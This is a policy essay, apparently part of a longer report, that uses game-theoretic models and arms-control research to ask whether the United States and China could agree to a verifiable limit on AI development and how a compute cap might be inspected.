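There is no negotiation over a verifiable limit to study, but game theory offers a partial substitute. A game-theoretic model assigns a number, called a payoff, to how much each country values each outcome. It can then be used to work out what a country seeking the highest payoff would do. Such models can show which beliefs would rule out a limit and which would only make one hard to reach, but not what Trump or Xi actually believes.

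### Two dilemmas

People who think racing is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument: we would like to stop, but if we don't build it, they will. In this game an unenforced promise of restraint would fail, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

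In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to restrain itself if the other does and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by being the only one to switch. Two countries can therefore end up racing even though neither would race if the other restrained itself.

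A treaty requires more than inspection if the race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a country has no reason to race once inspectors confirm that its rival is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would still gain by racing, so inspection helps only if countries respond to any cheating they discover in a way that removes the cheater's gain.

### A worked example

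The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. A catastrophe gives each −100. A country that races alone and avoids catastrophe gets W, and its rival gets 100 − W, so a higher W means the winner takes more. If both race and avoid catastrophe, either might win, and each gets 50 on average.

The chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 15% with two in the low-risk version, and 30% and 40% in the high-risk version. With low risk and W at 100, a lone racer has a 90% chance of getting 100 and a 10% chance of getting −100, for an expected payoff of 80. Its rival's expected payoff is −10. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 27.5.

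| Risk | W | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 27.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Low | 60 | 50 | 44 | 26 | 27.5 | Trust dilemma |
| High | 100 | 50 | 40 | −30 | −10 | Trust dilemma |
| High | 60 | 50 | 12 | −2 | −10 | Holding back is always better |

With low risk and a prize of 100, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the prize falls to 60, racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint, but holding back alone is still slightly worse than both countries racing. Higher risk has the same effect even if the winner takes everything. With high risk and a prize of 60, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because the danger added by a second racer outweighs what that racer can expect to win.

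At low risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when W is above about 67, and holding back is always better when W is below about 58. At high risk, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma at any value of W up to 100.

The two trust dilemmas require different amounts of trust. With low risk and W at 60, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do the same. With high risk and W at 100, it has to be more than two-thirds sure, because it would lose far more by holding back alone.

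The three claims in race framing correspond to parts of this game. "The first to get there wins" is a claim about W, "the rival is trying to get there first" is about how likely the other side is to race, and "restraint means losing" is about the payoff for holding back alone. If race framing persuades leaders that W is 100 when it is really 60, it can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, and so could block a limit. If W really is 100, the framing only describes the problem leaders already face. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a model of this kind can't show which explanation is correct.

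Neither side has to hold back to have an incident channel, so the channel is hardly part of the game. Suppose it lowers the risk with two racers from 15% to 12%. Each racer's average payoff then rises from 27.5 to 32, so both should want the channel while they race, as the sorting explanation predicts. But if the risk with one racer stays the same and W is 60, safer racing also raises, from 20% to 50%, the confidence each side needs before it holds back.

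All four cases also assume that both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a government that values AI mainly for growth or sales may not. If a race that avoids catastrophe were worth 80 to each side instead of 50, mutual racing at low risk would average 53, and both would choose it over mutual restraint. Trust and inspection would then be irrelevant. This may be closer than either dilemma to how David Sacks or the drafters of China's AI Plus see the situation.

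### Capability, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so taking fewer raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), lists the three things that drive the choice: the teams' research capability, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other.

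In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take several results from the model. Competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, because a small reduction in safety can then decide who wins. Restraint is harder when there are more competitors and when they know too much about each other's progress.

The finding about information poses a problem for testing agreements. If two governments exchange test scores and learn that their capabilities are close, both may speed up. But a government that knows its rival is complying with a limit has less reason to race, an effect the 2016 model leaves out because it includes no agreements. Negotiators who want to provide that reassurance without encouraging a race would look for ways to confirm that a model passed a safety test without revealing how capable it is.

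In this model, race talk would do harm by increasing enmity between teams. A team that hates the idea of its rival winning acts as if the prize were larger and takes more risk to win it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager applied this approach to states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, their central question is how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. In contest models, decisiveness usually means how reliably the stronger side wins. Under formulas from Roussel and colleagues, a country with a small lead (0.1 on their scale of capability) wins 73% of the time if both sides know fairly well what building superintelligence requires, but 62% of the time if they are twice as uncertain. Between near equals, a month of caution therefore reduces a country's chance of winning more when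 uncertainty is lower.

Roussel and colleagues also report that, in their model as in both earlier ones, a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for restraint. This supports the idea that the winner-takes-all belief causes much of the harm, although all three models include the assumption that states respond to the size of the prize.

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so the baseline pace is a safer race rather than a pause. The prisoner's dilemma in the report's title is therefore little evidence of whether countries could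 agree to a cap. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether an AGI race is a trust dilemma

Several philosophers and policy researchers argue that people who call the AGI race a prisoner's dilemma have misread their own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what a race would be like under these assumptions.

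Katzke and Futerman argue that even the state leading the race would risk a preventive attack by a rival, loss of control of its AI, and a seizure of power by the few people who command it. These dangers, they argue, are greater if the assumptions behind racing are true. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. The AI would give the leader a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped very suddenly, which would leave the least time to develop methods of control. They conclude that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so.

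A trust dilemma requires that racing alone be worse than mutual restraint. The argument fits this form because all of these dangers would threaten a lone racer, but they also have to be large enough. In the worked example, a 10% risk of catastrophe is too small to stop a country from racing for the whole prize. Katzke and Futerman give a similar case themselves. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A state that cares only about survival would build ASI. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%.

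They also claim that the confidence each side needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing, so verification "could be far from perfect". This holds only if nothing else changes, because the confidence needed also depends on what a country loses by holding back alone. In the worked example, the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is 60 in the high-risk trust dilemma and 22.5 in the low-risk one, yet the high-risk game requires more than three times as much confidence.

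Katzke and Futerman assign mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But they also say that a survival-minded state would regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, and they score holding back alone only one point below mutual racing. If that score were −100, each state would have to be about 93% confident that its rival would hold back. A government that shares their assumptions would probably want strong verification.

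Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma through a series of payoff tables. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, where mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, level with mutual restraint, because a decisive advantage may require a very long lead and not just being first to cross some threshold. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, to reflect what cooperation and deterrence could achieve.

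That last step assumes part of what it is meant to show. A government that doubts whether cooperation can reduce the danger has no reason to give mutual restraint a payoff of 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so their tables also can't show how much trust the two sides would need. They claim only that no rival is certain to race, not that a country should hold back if its rival were.

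Roussel and colleagues do not assume either dilemma. In their model the type of game depends on four things: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, how uncertain ASI is, and the cost of losing control of it. A country that wins while racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing has none. The model produces four situations, or "worlds":

| World | What each side does |
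|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, and neither would hold back even if the other did |
| Trust | Each holds back if it expects the other to |
| Safe Harmony | Both hold back whatever the other does |
| Subversion | The leader holds back and the follower races |

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable countries with little uncertainty, where losing safely is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1. Both countries race if a catastrophe is no worse than about −1.6. They are in a trust dilemma if it is between about −1.6 and −8.9, and both hold back regardless if it is worse than that. If the winner takes only 70% of the advantage, the trust dilemma begins at about −0.8.

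Someone who thinks a loss of control could mean human extinction would easily rate it worse than these thresholds. But the result depends on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. By the same formulas, a government that put the risk at 5% would still race unless it valued a catastrophe below about −2.9.

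They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the US government made lighter regulation a main tool of its AI policy, and none of it shows how Chinese leaders rate the danger.

These three papers do not independently confirm one another. Dung is an author of two of them, and the 2026 paper, which has not gone through peer review, has two authors who work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Together, the papers show that an AGI race is a trust dilemma for a government that takes loss of control seriously and expects it to harm the racer as well. A government that thinks the risk is small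 and the prize enormous still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and the papers do not prove it wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to discourage racing that needs neither trust nor inspectors. Each great power would threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence. If every government expected its rivals to wreck its project, none would attempt one. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, the means range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

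In the worked example, MAIM lowers the prize for racing alone. The example starts from the low-risk prisoner's dilemma and assumes that a successful attack returns the racer to an even split without changing the risk of catastrophe. If the attack is more than two-thirds likely to succeed, the game becomes a trust dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage could slow AI progress but probably couldn't stop it for good, because AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which a strike on a data centre doesn't undo. They add that large AI projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage. The threat would then rest on missiles alone, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret training run might start a war. They also argue that countries that expected to fight over AI might build systems to overpower each other, and that such systems could be harder to control.

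Katzke and Futerman describe a related dilemma for any state that races. If foreign spies can get into its project, rivals can steal enough to keep up, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack.

MAIM also depends on race framing, because it deters only if both governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous, and each knows that the other believes it. A Chinese leadership that saw AI mainly as an industrial tool would have little reason to attack an American project and might not take an American threat seriously. MAIM would therefore work best when both governments believe that the winner takes everything, which is also the belief that makes a negotiated cap hardest to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright, since a race could also lead to war and even a temporary halt would give researchers more time. But MAIM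 would be unreliable while the two governments hold such different public views of what AI is for.

### How growing compute wears down a pause

Trust-dilemma arguments are meant to show that rivals would not want to cheat. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that they would and asks how long an agreement could still hold. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, a gap close to current estimates of the American lead. It covers a future period of rapid progress that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months.

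The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, and at the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion contributes less each month because the follower has less left to copy. The follower then has to close the rest of the gap mainly through its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

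In a simplified version, the follower's own research advances at a steady speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, and the gap when the leader stops is *G*. The time the follower needs to catch up is then:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer the catch-up time is compared with the original lead. Gan inferred the 81% share for diffusion rather than measuring it. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out how much diffusion would make both true. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the simplified formula would put diffusion's share at only 58%. The Institute for Progress estimate of how far distillation shortens the American lead also suggests that diffusion helps the follower, but that estimate is uncertain too.

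If both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower draws level. A state's response window is the time it has to react to a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. If restarting takes no time, the leader's window is 12 months at the start of the pause.

The window shrinks even if everyone complies. The pause stops AI development but not the growth in chip supply, and in Gan's model each country's compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and can make the same progress in less time. After one year of compliance the window is 8.6 months, and after two years it is 5.7 months. An observer who compared only the two sides' AI capabilities would miss this change, because neither side's models have improved.

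Gan models the choice between pausing and racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a successful breakout, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other side advances. If inspectors catch a cheater before it breaks out, the result is an open race and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of catching it in time is therefore enough to make cheating no better than complying. As the window for detection shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more.

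Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the cost reaches this limit when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay. The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the pause can hold |
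|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |

Shared safety research helps sustain a pause by making it safer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe under a three-year pause falls by about a third if the follower matches the leader's safety work. In the game, this reduction makes compliance more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the pause can last more than six months longer. Testing agreements and joint safety work might therefore help a cap survive, as well as serving as a fallback when a cap is out of reach.

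The model's inputs are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and chose the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The game also uses much lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario behind it, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the scenario's risks, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the pause lasts almost no time, because neither country gains enough from the pause to justify the cost of monitoring.

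The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date. The window shrinks in every variant Gan tests that has one, and this follows directly from the assumption that compute keeps growing. A pause that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop the shrinking, but both economies would have to give up much more.

Gan's test is also lenient. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, which few defence ministries would accept. By Gan's formula, holding a breakout's chance of success to 10% from the start would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. The monitoring cost includes only resources and omits the transparency–security trade-off, the danger that thorough inspection will expose secrets. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, more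 than three times Gan's baseline.

Gan also assumes that a country is beaten once its rival passes the frozen frontier. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still finishes first, in month 39.6. If governments cared only about who finishes first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive and the leader would have less to fear. Race framing could shorten an agreement's life by making leaders treat any temporary loss of the lead as final.

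### Whether a lead makes restraint affordable

Some advocates of rapid development argue that a country far enough ahead can slow down at the critical moment and use its lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman call this lead a "safety-buffer". Gan's model is a fair test of the argument because it includes both the leader's time and the danger from the follower.

The model contradicts the claim that restraint means losing, at least for a country in the leader's position. At full speed the leader devotes half its compute to improving its models. It could cut that share to 0.85% and still finish first, because the follower has so little to copy from a slow leader. But this would lower the global chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 72%, because the period would last almost four years and the follower would be running dangerous models of its own during that time.

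A short, complete halt works better. If the leader stops for 12 months, the longest it can without the follower overtaking it, and puts the freed compute into safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. The halt helps much less if the leader gives all the compute to its customers during that time, which leaves the risk at 71%. The leader could reduce the risk to 57% without slowing at all by moving compute from customers to safety research.

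These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI to intervene. If the follower finishes too, a 12-month American-style halt leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, barely below the 99% of a full-speed race. If the follower also does safety research as productive as the leader's, the chance falls to 62%. A lead can therefore reduce the risk from a country's own AI, but it does little to reduce the risk from a rival's unless the winner can and will shut the rival down.

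Some domestic safety rules increase global risk in the model. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if one ignores the follower, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower is included. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up and runs equally dangerous models without a ceiling.

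If the leader halts alone, it also loses its lead, because the follower catches up after 12 months and the leader must then resume from level. A mutual pause can last longer because it preserves the gap. If both sides comply and the first to finish ends the danger, a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%.

A large lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but it can also leave the follower with little to gain from a treaty. When Gan gives the leader a 60% chance of control in an open race instead of 50%, a pause can last only 2.9 months. The model treats these two effects separately, so it can't show which is stronger. Roussel and colleagues find a similar asymmetry. In their formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with a moderate lead, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once a catastrophe is worth less than about −1.4, but the follower keeps racing until it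 is worth less than about −3.6, so only the leader pauses between those values.

The case for using an existing lead to pause is therefore much stronger than the case for racing to extend it. Under Gan's assumptions, a six-month lead already allows a year's halt. Halving what the follower learns from the leader, for instance through better security against theft and distillation, would extend that to about 15 months without any acceleration. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, Gan's stand-in for tighter chip controls, would allow 13.5 months. Gan doesn't estimate either measure's cost or feasibility. But anyone who favors racing for a longer lead first has to show that the extra months would be worth the risks taken to gain them.

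## Whether limits could be checked, and what inspection would reveal

Gan's model leaves out the risk that a rival's inspectors could learn a country's secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They say fear of secret cheating can't explain this on its own, because a country could always dispel that fear by letting inspectors see everything.

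An agreement needs inspections that would probably detect cheating. But the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack or outbuild the inspected country than keep the agreement. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. If proving compliance takes more inspection than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

### How much inspection an agreement needs

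Coe and Vaynman's model shows what sets the minimum. Suppose a country could arm in secret. In each period the effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Success is worth *D* more to the cheater than being caught. *S* is what the agreement saves both sides by sparing them an arms race or a war, and the other side can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the country will comply if:

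λD − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S

The left side is the expected gain from cheating for one period. The right side is the expected loss, because the other country withdraws the reward if it detects the effort or if the effort succeeds.

Suppose, for example, that *λ* is 10%, *k* is close to zero and *S* is 1. The other side then needs a 33% chance of detecting cheating in each period if *D* is 4, and a 78% chance if *D* is 8. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detecting cheating in each period would expose too much, an agreement is possible when *D* is 4 but not when it is 8.

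Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. A Chinese or American refusal to open a data centre could be misread just as easily.

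Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. Together, the three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But officials who resist inspection may exaggerate its danger. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

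### What changes if AI is decisive

A belief that AI is decisive makes an agreement harder to reach. The belief raises *D*, so each side demands closer inspection of the other. It also raises the value of what inspectors might learn, such as a training method or the weak point of a data centre, so each side will tolerate less inspection of itself.

Fear of the race instead lowers the detection rate that governments need. In the example with *D* at 8, suppose both governments also decide that an open race could end in catastrophe, so that avoiding the race is worth 2 instead of 1. The required detection rate then falls back from 78% to 33%. As in the models of racing, a limit is hardest to reach when leaders believe the prize is large but don't believe the race is dangerous.

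In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing but compliance, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive new weapon. Inspectors could then see everything, and the other side would be no worse off than without an agreement. So in this model, the belief that the winner takes everything can rule out a limit only because inspection would expose secrets, and inspection methods that reveal less would weaken that belief's effect.

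That result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a country can't arm very far in a single period, before its rival can react. This assumption may not hold for AI. If an AI project could go from harmless to decisive within weeks, even perfect detection might come too late.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make it hardest to verify limits without exposing secrets. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to look more closely at a technology when its military and civilian uses look the same, and they can learn more unrelated secrets when it is widely used.

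| | Narrow use | Use throughout the military and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted visits |
| Military uses hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: close inspection needed, and states accept it | Cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

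Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, because a military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and inspecting that code could reveal a great deal about other weapons and products. They suggest that agreements regulate how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, but a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

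Their forecast is strongest for limits on military AI. A ceiling on the computation used to train any model applies to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors don't need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the powers that failed to limit air and land forces between the wars. A ban on all mechanised vehicles would have been easier to check, but those powers would have lost their civilian vehicles too. A compute limit would likewise restrict civilian AI, which would be a serious drawback for a government that values AI mainly for economic growth.

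### Checking a compute limit, step by step

Compute is easier to inspect than code. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors would need to confirm that declared chips are doing only what their owners say, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. The most detailed proposal for doing so is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop work towards superintelligence.

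**Declaring chips.** Under the draft, each government has 120 days to list every large cluster of AI chips, with its location, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, and must update the list at least every 90 days. Any large cluster missing from the list is a violation, though the list alone won't expose it. Governments could start now, since they can require owners to report. The list would also show a rival where to strike. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared sites partly because such sites are easier to disable, and a government that thinks AI is decisive would fear exactly that.

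**Counting chips.** Inspectors would compare the list with sales records and factory output to find chips that left the factory but never reached a declared site. This is fairly practical for new chips, because few factories can make them. The comparison would reveal each side's production and customers, and any smuggled chips. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues still reject tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

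Inspectors who visit data centres can confirm that the declared chips are present and haven't been swapped or moved. Visits could start soon, but inspectors might also see a site's layout and defences. Chips that report their own location would reveal less, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports. Scher and colleagues accept an earlier estimate that security features able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state are two to five years away. Fitting them to existing chips might take one to two years more, if inspectors are already tracking the chips. Until then, Scher and colleagues see no workable substitute for physical inspection except destroying the chips.

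**Classifying workloads.** Inspectors must also tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one, which is called inference. This check catches secret training runs inside a declared data centre, but it brings inspectors closest to model weights, customers' data and training methods. The United Nations brief lists the split between training and inference as something states can verify now or soon. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, questions whether totals for training and inference are enough. It proposes recording evidence of every pass of data through a model, including the time and the chip involved. Trusted machines would then repeat some of the computations. To limit leaks and evasion, the system would cut the equipment off from outside networks and wipe its memory. In an online discussion of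 the paper, a participant suggests starting with checks on inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

Satellites, electricity use, informers and financial records can reveal an undeclared data centre. A country's own satellites reveal only what is visible from above, while a surprise visit to a suspicious building also exposes whatever is inside, including unrelated military work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as independent verification and notes that public information on these data centres is often incomplete.

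How well this last step works depends on the size of the site. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements with their calculation that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. The other times are extrapolated from that figure, assuming larger clusters work just as efficiently.

| Hidden H100s, or equivalent | How easy they are to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
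|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find them | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A cheater could break the 10²⁴ limit in about four months with a cluster that inspectors might well miss. To break a limit 100 times higher in the same time, it would have to hide 10,000 chips. The stricter limit offers more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection are informed guesses, and no one has tested them against a state trying to hide its chips.

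### What escapes a count of compute

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and the draft doesn't require developers to report runs below 10²². Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven.

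Limits on training compute can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The developer's compute total includes its own training run but not the much larger one that produced the model it copies. Inspectors with access to the training data might recognise another model's answers, but they would have that access only for runs above a certain size.

A limit on training also leaves inference unrestricted. Many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer, so a country could get more out of an old model by running it on more chips. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many have published weights, which governments could not recall. Their draft therefore caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations. They say that if someone had already trained a model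 that was dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive inspections.

Inspectors can narrow each of these gaps, but only by examining research, data or everyday use as well as chips. Counting only chips exposes fairly little that is secret, though it catches less each year. Wider inspection would make a limit last longer, but it would expose the secrets that a government in a race most wants to keep.

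### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues try to close most of the gaps at once. Their aim is to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades, so the limits are low:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² operations | Inspectors from both countries must approve it |
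| Training below 10²² operations | No report needed |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in declared, monitored sites |

Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban even repeating that run. It allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Developers of monitored runs would have to hand over all their training code and data to an international technical body for review. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the site, and either could refuse permission. The inspectors couldn't remove devices or data, but they could remember a useful idea. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, which would limit what a run could reveal. A company with a valuable secret method would still have to disclose it to get it approved, or stop using it in such runs.

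The United States and China would initially run the treaty's executive council and decide by consensus. If they disagreed, existing limits would stay in place, although the technical body's director could change them for 30 days in an emergency. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the draft proposes an arrangement like the one that lets Taiwan accept nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

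The ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence is the most contested part. Scher and colleagues say that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned research. They would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which is much less reliable than counting chips because an algorithm can exist as an idea in someone's head.

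The draft would also let most AI chips keep running. A government that left the agreement could therefore start a large training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing models. Critics might fear that monitoring chips and researchers would strengthen authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more.

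The central objection is that the two governments lack a motive. The draft would require the United States to give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They think leaders who believed there was even a 10% chance of human extinction would agree to a halt. In effect, they are saying that verification can't help the two governments until they stop seeing superintelligence as a prize. The draft includes early steps for governments that haven't reached that point, starting with measures to build confidence and share information.

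### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, offers a deal in which development continues for longer. Its scenario, called Plan A, is written as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, and the plan delays it until 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

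Plan A addresses the trade-off partly by removing secrets. It would require AI research to be public, so inspectors would have fewer ideas to steal and outsiders could judge whether a model was safe. But publication would also give the leader's advances to its rival and everyone else. A government that thinks a few months' lead is decisive would see this as deliberately losing the race.

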